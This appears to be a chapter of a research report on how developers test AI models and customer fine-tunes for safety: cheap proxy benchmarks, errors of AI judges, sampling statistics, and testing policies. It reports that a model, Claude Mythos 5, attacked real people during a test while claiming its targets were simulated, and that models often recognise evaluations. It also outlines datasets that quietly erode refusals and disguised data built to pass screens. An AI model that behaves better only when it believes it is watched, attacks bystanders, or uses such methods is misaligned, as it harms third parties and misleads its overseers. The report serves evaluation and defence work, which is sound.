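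| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts needed | Correlation from the same number of random prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Random prompts did slightly better than chosen ones on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts reached 0.90, while the adaptive method had not reached it after 3,000. A tester should therefore try a random subset before calibrating anything.

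At 10 cents per answer, the full HarmBench costs $40 per model and 17 prompts cost $1.70. Testing all 8,530 public adapters in Kliukovkin's count would therefore cost about $14,500 with the 17 prompts, compared with about $341,000 for the full benchmark. The saving is trivial for a single flagship release, because the fixed test is not the expensive part of red-teaming it.

A short test also has the same weaknesses as the full one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored well on HarmBench tended to score badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. A fine-tune that refuses more of everything would look safer on HarmBench, and a ten-prompt version would make the same mistake.

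### Why a good correlation can fail between versions

Both studies judged their short tests mainly by how well they worked across very different models. A developer comparing a release with its predecessor has a harder task, because the two may be almost equally safe. Suppose that a proxy's score is the true attack success rate plus an unrelated error. The correlation between proxy and truth is then

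ρ = σ_models / √(σ_models² + σ_error²),

where σ_models is the spread (standard deviation) of the true rates and σ_error is the spread of the errors. If unrelated models differ by 20 percentage points and the errors by 10, the correlation is 0.89. If successive versions of one model differ by only 2 points and the errors stay the same size, it drops to 0.20. The proxy is no less accurate than before, but its errors now swamp the differences it is supposed to detect.

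Two versions of one model may share some of the proxy's error, which cancels out when the tester compares them. If shared error leaves only 2 points of independent error, the correlation rises to 0.71. The tester can find out how much error the versions share only by running both the proxy and the expensive test on several pairs of versions and comparing the changes in score.

Versions of a model can be too similar for a small test to tell apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete data for 134 models, which form 8,911 pairs, and a 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of the pairs on at least one benchmark. Of the 41 pairs it couldn't distinguish, 24 were different snapshots or sizes of models from the same company. Yet in a typical one of these 41 pairs, the two models' answers were scored differently on 1,052 of about 5,000 prompts.

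Individual answers are therefore a better sign of change than the total. The same researchers stored models' answers to 500 prompts, queried 16 services again, and matched each service to the model whose stored answers were most similar. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A customer could use the method to detect when a provider changes a model unannounced, and then pay for a proper test. The comparison shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is for better or worse.

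### The judge is a proxy too

Every automated test in the earlier sections relies on a judge, which is a cheap substitute for a careful human reader. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer three times, for compliance, relevance to the request and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores passed their thresholds.

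Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand, and reviewers re-examined the 84 on which the judge and the labeller disagreed. After the review, the judge agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones (58 of 246). Before the review, the miss rate was 28.5%. Because the reviewers looked only at disagreements, they couldn't catch cases in which the judge and the labeller were both wrong.

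The effect on a measured rate is

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

If an attack works on 40% of requests, this judge will report about 32%. Missed answers alone would lower the figure to 30.6%, but false alarms raise it slightly. If the attack works on only 1% of requests, the judge will report about 3%, because false alarms outnumber real successes. With these error rates, the judge understates true rates above about 9% and overstates lower ones.

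The errors matter even more when a rule has a threshold, such as FAR.AI's 75% for a universal jailbreak. With the average error rates, an attack would have to work on 98% of requests to be measured at 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the harmful answers and raised no false alarms, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67% and fall short. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. But the judge's misses may partly explain why FAR.AI found none in biology for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

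The 23.6% miss rate also depends on how FAR.AI chose the answers, so it shouldn't be carried over to a test with a different mix of results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, FAR.AI picked 400 answers, about half of them from those the judge had labeled successes. Among the 206 that the judge had labeled failures, people found 58 harmful answers, or 28%. If the judge labeled only 20% of attempts successes in another test, and 28% of the rest were again harmful, the true success rate would be 42% and the judge would have missed more than half of the harmful answers.

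The validation also doesn't give a miss rate for the best-defended models, because the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successful attacks after the review. FAR.AI argues that judge errors don't change its comparison between models, and the miss rates for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%) are indeed close. For other pairs of models, a difference in miss rates could look like an improvement in safety. If an attack works 40% of the time on both versions of a model, but the judge misses 24% of harmful answers from the old version and 35% from the new one, the measured success rate will fall from about 30% to 26%.

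*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. The researchers gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers, produced by one attack on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One researcher labelled all the answers and counted 48 successes, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The judges reported rates from 1.9% to 7.7% and missed between 3 and 35 of the 48 successes.

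| Judge | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, which made the model look safer. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons, which made it look less safe. Changing the threshold on a single judge also had a large effect. The success rate was 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

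All eight judges found a second attack far stronger, by 58 to 91 percentage points. An imperfect judge can detect a difference that large, but successive releases may differ by only a few points. One person's labels don't settle what counts as harmful either. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own, so judges often disagree because nobody has defined harm for them.

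### Correcting a proxy with a random sample

A developer doesn't have to choose between a cheap, biased measurement and an accurate, expensive one. Survey statisticians combine the two by double sampling. Applied to fine-tunes, this means running the proxy on every model and the expensive test on a random part of them, then using the models that had both to correct the overall average:

corrected average = test average in the sample + b × (proxy average for all models − proxy average in the sample).

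b is the slope of the line that best predicts the test result from the proxy. Suppose a provider runs a proxy on 2,100 fine-tunes and gets an average harm rate of 12%. It picks 100 at random for the expensive test. Those 100 average 10% on the proxy and 25% on the test, and the slope is 1.5. The corrected average is 25% + 1.5 × (12% − 10%) = 28%. The proxy was badly wrong about the level of harm but still useful, because it showed that the sample was slightly safer than the whole group.

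How many models should get the expensive test depends on how well the proxy predicts it and how much cheaper it is. For a given budget, the share that gives the most precise average is

√[((1 − ρ²) / ρ²) × (proxy cost / test cost)],

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and test. With ρ = 0.9 and a proxy that costs a hundredth as much as the test,

√[(0.19 / 0.81) × 0.01] ≈ 0.048,

or about 1 model in 21. The table shows how the share changes with the correlation at the same cost ratio, and how the total bill compares with using only the expensive test to reach the same precision.

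| Correlation between proxy and test | Share given the expensive test | Cost compared with the expensive test alone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 in 6 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 21 | 28% |

If each proxy run costs $2 and each test $200, the provider in the example pays $4,200 for 2,100 proxy runs and $20,000 for 100 tests. Reaching the same precision with the expensive test alone would take about 437 tests and cost about $87,000. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 saves so little that it may not be worth building. The formula assumes that the models represent a larger stream, such as all the fine-tunes that customers will make. The correlation used must also be the one within that stream, which could be far lower than the one a researcher measured across unrelated models.

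The result is an average over models, so it doesn't identify the worst one. If one of the 2,100 fine-tunes is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has less than a 5% chance of including it. The proxy might not flag it either. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the proxy's correlation with them is 0.9, its prediction for an individual model is typically off by about 4.4 points, and the largest error among 2,100 models would be around 15 points by chance alone. The error could be much larger for a fine-tune that fails in a way the proxy can't detect.

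A provider worried about the worst case should also test the models with the most alarming proxy scores. It has to keep those results out of the random sample, because including them would make the estimated average too high.

### When the model recognises the test

Both proxies and full tests can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in the institute's trials, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), warns that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

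A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company reports these figures with little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

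A dispute over a July 2026 incident shows why the direction matters. During a cyber test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. A higher score alone can't settle the question, because either one could produce it.

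Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

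Good behaviour in tests can be weak evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without harm put the harm rate below 0.3%. But if the model recognises 96% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 measure its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to 7.5%. This is the worst case, and it applies mainly to tests of what a model does on its own initiative, such as deception or sabotage. In a misuse test, a model that refuses a suspicious request because it looks like a test will probably also refuse the same request from a real criminal.

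Reusing a test set makes its results less reliable. Prompts that circulate publicly can end up in training data, and a developer that tunes its model against the same prompts every month will improve its score on them even if nothing else improves. A fixed list of 25 prompts is easier to memorise than a benchmark of thousands, so shortening a test to save money also makes it easier for a model to pass by having seen the prompts before.

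Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested ways to detect models that behave differently when tested. They instructed models to be especially cautious, either throughout the test or only in certain parts, and looked for improbable answer patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. This check caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious only in parts, but 35% of those that were cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier scores raised detection to 94–97%.

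The pattern check also flagged 10% of normal models by design, which would mean 500 false alarms among 5,000 normal fine-tunes. The researchers produced the behaviour with instructions, and a model that had learned it in training might be harder to catch. The comparison with earlier scores works only if at least one of those scores is undistorted. If a model has recognised nearly every test since its first release, its past scores are distorted in the same way as the new ones.

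Testers can replace the prompts regularly, but they must first calibrate new candidates on many models to find the most informative ones. Running 500 candidates on 192 models takes 96,000 answers, which cost $9,600 at 10 cents each. A large provider could spread that cost over thousands of fine-tunes and repeat the calibration several times a year. New wording helps against memorisation, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar situation as artificial.

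## What fine-tuning does to safety, and which fine-tunes need their own test

Besides making each test cheaper, a provider can save money by using one test result for a group of similar fine-tunes. This works only if the models in the group are about equally safe. Fine-tuning often changes a model's safety, and the size of the change depends on the data, the training and even the language of the test.

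Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They found that a small number of harmful training examples could undo a model's safety training. Ordinary harmless datasets could also weaken its refusals, so a provider can't limit its tests to customers whose data looks suspicious.

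### How harmless data weakens refusals

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests will also refuse some harmless ones that resemble them. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to answer those harmless requests can teach it to refuse less in general. To test this, they reworded harmless instructions to make a model more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Llama Guard, an AI model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the examples in the resulting dataset, SafeOff.

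They fine-tuned three small open models on this data and had an AI judge score the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The table shows the average scores on AdvBench.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary instructions | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SafeOff | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

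Training on ordinary instructions had almost no effect on safety, while training on SafeOff did 30% to 50% as much damage as training on openly harmful data. A customer might not notice the damage in normal use, because Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5% of 200 ordinary instructions after training on SafeOff, compared with 3.0% before.

When Wang, Hu and colleagues raised SafeOff's share of a 1,000-example dataset from 10% to 100%, the proportion of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 11% to 94%. The average harm score rose only from 1.33 to 2.47, so many of those answers can't have been very harmful. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to 1,000 SafeOff ones gave limited protection. The model still failed to refuse at least 79% of harmful requests in all but one mixture. The number of SafeOff examples may therefore matter more than their share of the dataset.

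A provider can look for this kind of data before training by running the base model on the training prompts and counting refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 examples, which the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training, the harm scores rose in the same order, at 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. But the refusal count can mislead. In another experiment, the model initially refused 91% of the prompts in one dataset and 94% in another. After training on the first, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests, compared with 5% after training on the second. The researchers think the model fitted the second dataset by learning a narrow rule about its wording. They trained only one model per dataset, so only large differences like this one are reliable.

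Customers could produce similar data without meaning any harm. A hospital or a security company might fine-tune a model because it refuses too many legitimate questions.

### How much the results vary

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets. They used four LoRA configurations and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, producing 400 models. They sent each model 1,840 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard judge the responses. The table covers the four datasets whose answers a program can check. It shows the share of responses Llama Guard flagged for the most accurate copy of each model, which is the one a customer would probably keep.

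| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (original model) | 9% | 5% | 27% | 7% |
| School mathematics | 11% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 11% | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| Multiple-choice science | 11% | 7% | 49% | 36% |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17% | 8% | 5% | 7% |

Mathematics training made Qwen3-4B look much safer and Llama-3.2-1B slightly less safe, so a provider can't predict the result from the dataset alone. It can't do so from the base model alone either, because Qwen3-4B's rate ranged from 5% to 49% depending on the data. (The judge's mistakes explain much of the 49%.)

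The choice of test prompts can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model safer. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

The measured harm also depends on when in training the model is tested. In most of these experiments, the harm rate rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions, and its safety score fell from about 5 to 4 early on and then to below 1. Testing an early copy would have overstated the final harm in the first study and missed most of it in the second. As with Tulu 3's training stages, the provider has to test the copy that customers will use.

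In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) give the most detailed evidence on language and training settings. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples split equally between English, Korean and Chinese. Before and after training, they sent it 291 harmful requests in each of four languages and had an AI judge, Qwen3Guard, flag unsafe or controversial answers.

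Averaged over three random seeds, the flagged rate in Korean rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. It rose by 4.4 percentage points in Chinese and did not detectably change in English, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem. Testing only in the training languages isn't enough either. The Korean rate rose just as much when the researchers left all Korean examples out of the training data, and the rate rose by 11.7 points in Thai, which was never in the training data.

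They also changed the learning rate and training length, with one seed per setting. The table shows the rise in the flagged rate, in percentage points.

| Training setting | Korean | English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Half the learning rate | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Twice the learning rate | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| Half the training | 21.0 | 4.8 |
| Twice the training | 11.3 | 1.4 |

With the original settings, the Korean rate rose by 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points across the three seeds. Changing the learning rate therefore made about as much difference as changing the seed, while changing the training length made more. The shortest training did the most damage, so a provider can't assume that a light fine-tune is safe. It also can't judge safety by how far the weights have moved, because when Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes to the weights as large as those from fine-tuning, the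 Korean rate stayed about the same.

A model's measured safety can depend on settings chosen after training, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues in which changing the temperature substantially changed the measured safety of fine-tuned models. Nikkumbh and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking the model's most likely next word. That makes a test repeatable, but a product that uses a higher temperature may behave differently, so the provider should also test at that temperature.

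Compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, can also affect safety. One common 4-bit format raised the flagged rate by an average of 2.9 points across the four languages, both for the original Tiny Aya model and for its fine-tunes. Tests of a different 4-bit format detected no change in the original model.

### When the judge misreads a fine-tune

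The high rates for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science come largely from a flaw in the test. These models had learned to reply with a single letter, and many still did so when given a harmful request. Llama Guard flagged many of the letters as unsafe, although a bare "C" contains no harmful information and reflects a loss of ability rather than safety. The 5% for Qwen3-4B after true-or-false training could be unreliable for the same reason, since that training also produced many incoherent answers.

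Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, and a high value means the answers may be gibberish. Testers could also put their safety questions into the format the fine-tune was trained on.

Judges can give conflicting results even when the answers make sense. In the same study, one judge measured whether answers were harmful, and another measured whether the model complied with the request. For Llama-3.2-1B, the harm rate fell as training on general instructions continued, while compliance rose. A provider has to decide which of these measures it cares about before it compares fine-tunes.

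Changes in style can also mislead a judge. Nikkumbh and colleagues asked three native Korean speakers from outside the team to read answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. On prompts where Qwen3Guard measured a rise of 14.1 points, the readers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4, so the damage was real but smaller than the judge's score indicated. A member of the team also read samples and detected no significant rise. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, two readers found a rise and two didn't.

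Running the judge on harmless prompts offers a cheaper check. After fine-tuning, Qwen3Guard flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to harmless questions. If that entire increase was a reaction to the new style, the true rise on harmful requests was

12.7 − 5.5 = 7.2 points,

which is close to what the human readers found. The correction is rough, because the questions were written to look dangerous and some of the flagged answers may really have been harmful.

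A judge that can choose only between "safe" and "unsafe" also hides confused answers, which neither refuse nor clearly help. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a test of Tiny Aya Global with harmful prompts that mixed languages. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 66% of the requests and gave confused answers to about 30%, so a two-way score would have rated it 96% safe. Models fine-tuned on English data gave confused answers about 45% of the time. Confused answers may be harmless, but they aren't evidence that the model will refuse when it understands the request.

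### What one evaluation pass costs

Nikkumbh and colleagues ran their main fine-tunes on an Apple laptop, and each took about 78 minutes. One evaluation pass had 2,463 requests: 1,164 harmful ones, 999 harmless ones that looked harmful, and 300 ordinary tasks. The model read 935,000 tokens and wrote 473,000 in that pass.

On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the researchers measured a writing speed of about 142 tokens a second with eight answers in progress at once. At that speed, writing the answers takes

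473,000 / 142 ≈ 3,330 seconds,

or about 55 minutes. Generating one answer at a time would take more than five hours. The A100 would also train the model faster than a laptop does, so on the same machine the evaluation could take longer than the training it checks.

At $2 an hour for the processor, the pass costs about $1.85, plus the judge's computing time. Running it on all 180 fine-tunes in the earlier example would cost about $330. A larger model would cost more to test, but for small models the automated part of the test is almost free.

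Human reading costs up to about 45 times as much as the machine time. One of the Korean readers took at most 101 minutes to mark 640 answers, which comes to up to $84 at $50 an hour and covers only one language. Reading a sample of that size for each of the 180 fine-tunes would cost about $15,000. Grouping fine-tunes is therefore most useful for saving human labour.

The pass is still only a fixed test set of direct requests, so it can't replace an adaptive attack.

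### Screening the data before training

A provider could also screen the fine-tuning data before training. Ordinary moderation tools check whether each example contains harmful text, and SafeOff passes that check. Newer methods try to measure how training on an example would change the model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues score each example by the change it would cause in the weights. They first fine-tune the base model twice, once on harmful examples and once on pairs of answers in which it learns to prefer the safer one. The resulting changes give them a harmful direction and a safe direction. For each new example, they calculate the change that a single training step would make and compare it with both directions:

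risk = sum of [cos(change, harmful direction) − cos(change, safe direction)].

The sum covers every table of weights that LoRA adapts. The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. A high score means the example pushes the model more towards the harmful version than the safe one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the scores reflected the examples' risk on three models and two datasets. They also report that the scores transferred to other model families and from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

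Scoring an example takes about as much computation as training on it once, so screening adds roughly a third to the computation needed for a fine-tune that passes through its data three times. The two reference fine-tunes need to be run only once for each base model.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, avoid repeating the work for every base model. They use three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, to read the data. In each one, they find the layers that most affect refusals and record the activations there for safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests. The main directions within each set of activations define a safe subspace and an unsafe subspace. The score for a new example is

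risk = average over the three models of (share in unsafe subspace − share in safe subspace),

where each share is the fraction of the activation vector's squared length that lies in that subspace. The software then removes the riskiest examples, or keeps them but excludes the riskiest passages from training.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four models they had not used in the scoring. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the models were trained on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions.

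| Model | All the data | Random examples removed | DataShield's riskiest examples removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-medium | 62.0% | 59.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.1% | 41.8% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 22.1% | 8.8% |

The models lost at most half a point on a test of general usefulness. Reading an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring a dataset with three models of seven or eight billion weights takes roughly as much as one training pass on one of them. The provider only has to score each dataset once, and all 180 fine-tunes in the earlier example could use the result.

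Screening still doesn't replace a test, since 9% to 17% of harmful requests succeeded after DataShield had removed the riskiest examples. The high rates without screening also show how hard it is to certify a dataset as safe. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca as their ordinary data and found almost no damage. The two teams used different models, prompts and measures. The rates in the table were also measured after training, so they may include weaknesses the models already had.

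People can also write training data designed to get past a screen. Wang, Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Halawi and colleagues that disguises harmful requests and answers so that each training example looks harmless to a moderation tool. A similar method might work against the newer screens, so a provider with malicious customers can't rely on a clean screening result.

A screen that scores examples one at a time could also miss effects that depend on how they combine. For example, poisoned data might have little effect alone but more when mixed with clean data. If the result were a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, a test of the finished model could miss it too, unless the prompts happened to include the trigger.

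### Provider services and open weights

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service is well placed to use these methods because it sees the customer's data, runs the training and can test the result before anyone uses it, as OpenAI and Microsoft do with their automated checks. It can also keep its own filters around the finished model. The experiments in this section used open models with at most 27 billion weights, so they are only indirect evidence about larger commercial models behind such filters.

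Nobody has the same overview of fine-tunes made from open weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) counted about 2,700 Hugging Face models tagged as derivatives of just four small base models, each with one to two billion weights. Untagged and private derivatives would add to that number.

Han and Takahashi ran 15 public benchmarks on a selection of these models. Compared with Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, seven public fine-tunes ranged from 14.2 points worse on safety to 6.2 points better, with an average loss of 3.1 points. They chose models with good documentation, so the average may not hold for the rest. One of the seven was labeled "Abliterated", a common name for models whose makers have removed their refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points worse. Such a surprisingly small drop is a reason to doubt that an average over fixed prompts would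 catch every unsafe model.

A basic check of all 2,700 derivatives, with one evaluation pass each at $1.85, would cost about $5,000, and probably less because these models are smaller than Tiny Aya. The main obstacle is not the cost but that the base model's developer doesn't control the derivatives, and their makers may lack the skill to test them and, depending on the law, may have no duty to do so. In practice, the organisation that downloads a model and puts it into a product may be the first to test it.

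Han and Takahashi also offer a repair that extracts a safety adjustment from the original model once and attaches it to its fine-tunes without further training. This raised the safety score of the Llama models by about 8.5 points on average. But on the Qwen models, the gains came with a sharper trade-off against needless refusals and general ability, so the repaired models need their own tests.

### Which fine-tunes can share a test

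The table sets out what the experiments suggest about sharing a test when two fine-tunes differ in only one respect.

| What differs | Evidence | Can they share a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Korean flagged rate of 15.5% to 19.2% | Yes, with a safety margin |
| Learning rate, from half to double | Korean rise of 13.1 to 16.5 points | Probably, with a safety margin |
| Training length, from half to double | Korean rise of 11.3 to 21.0 points | No |
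| Dataset | Harm score of 1.13 or 2.82 for Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Base model | Korean rise of 12.7 points for Tiny Aya and 21.1 for Granite | No |
| Language of use | Rise of 0.9 points in English and 12.7 in Korean | No |
| Compression | Rise of 2.9 points with one format, none detected with another | No |

The margin matters when a result is close to the provider's limit. Suppose a provider blocks any fine-tune with a Korean flagged rate above 18%. Nikkumbh and colleagues' three seeds scored 15.5%, 18.9% and 19.2%, so a provider that tested only the first would have cleared all three, although two exceed the limit. If it had applied one model's result to the whole group only when that result was at least four points below the limit, it would have tested the other two separately. Three seeds are too few to set such a margin with confidence, so the provider should also test a few randomly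 chosen members of each group and widen the margin if they differ more than expected.

Letting the three seeds share a test would reduce the 180 fine-tunes in the earlier example to 60 groups. If the five learning rates all lie within the fourfold range that Nikkumbh and colleagues tried, they can probably share too:

4 training lengths × 3 adapter sizes = 12 groups.

Reading a sample of answers for 12 models would cost about $1,000 instead of $15,000. The adapter sizes stay separate because Nikkumbh and colleagues used only one, so their results don't show whether different sizes are equally safe.

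Some fine-tunes should get their own test even if they fit into a group. One is a fine-tune on prompts that the base model often refuses, because among datasets with nothing harmful in them, this kind damaged safety the most. Another is any fine-tune whose training data the provider can't inspect. A fine-tune should also get a new test when the customer adds examples to a dataset that has already passed, even if every new example looks clean.

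## When developers and regulators require a new test

The leading AI companies don't run every safety test on every version of a model. Each has a written policy on when a full assessment is due, and laws in the European Union and California also set conditions that require one. Most of these rules concern dangerous capabilities, such as the ability of a model without safeguards to help a novice make a biological weapon. Red-teaming checks whether the safeguards hold, and it has to be more thorough for models with more dangerous capabilities, because they need stronger safeguards.

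### From three months to six

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023 and at first required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company changed the requirement to a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. For example, doubling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute fourfold.

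Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the three-month interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a round of evaluations that finished three days late, and the company believes the extra time improved the results. Some evaluations had also left out basic ways of getting a model to do its best, such as letting it reason step by step. Omitting these can make a model look less capable than it is.

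For a developer that releases a new version every two months, the longer interval could cut full assessments from four a year to two, each covering three releases. A company could then release a new model based on test results that are months old, if the model used less than four times the effective compute of the last one tested. The argument for allowing this is that fully testing the final model delays the launch, which gives the company a reason to rush the test. An older result may also be good enough if the earlier model was far from dangerous.

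Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that passed testing was supposed to be far enough below the danger threshold that a successor would need six times the effective compute to reach it. A successor with four times the compute would still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5. But Anthropic's methods couldn't measure this buffer with confidence, and in October 2024 it replaced the requirement with informal estimates of how further progress would change the results.

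The distance between models and capability thresholds has also shrunk. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. This kind of buffer also covers only capabilities, and a model can become easier to attack without a large increase in compute, as Tulu 3 did between stages of its post-training.

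Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, a small update, in August 2025. In an addendum to the system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests), the company explained that the new model met neither of the rule's conditions when compared with Claude Opus 4. The policy therefore didn't require a comprehensive assessment, and Anthropic voluntarily ran a smaller set of tests.

### Anthropic's current rule

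Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model release. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally.

A release triggers its own risk analysis only if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable than every model covered by its published risk analyses. For a model used only inside the company, the trigger is a significantly higher risk of serious misalignment or of automated research, and Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly", so the company's judgement has replaced the fourfold rule. The policy has no separate trigger for customers' fine-tunes.

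An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. That review could confirm that a report came out on time, but it doesn't cover the quality of the tests behind the report.

The policy also lets Anthropic analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes almost 60 pages mainly to Claude Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, and about one page to all the other models. The argument that the two main models are safe also relies partly on experience with earlier ones. This saves a lot of work, but Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

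Anthropic keeps attacking its own safeguards between Risk Reports, using red-teaming, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find a jailbreak) and intelligence about real attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that in October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. The method is an automated system called Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than people did in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. In a separate cyber test, it broke the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, in half an hour to three and a half hours. At that speed, Anthropic could attack the safeguards of every release, even if it writes a full Risk Report only twice a year.

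### OpenAI's two levels of testing

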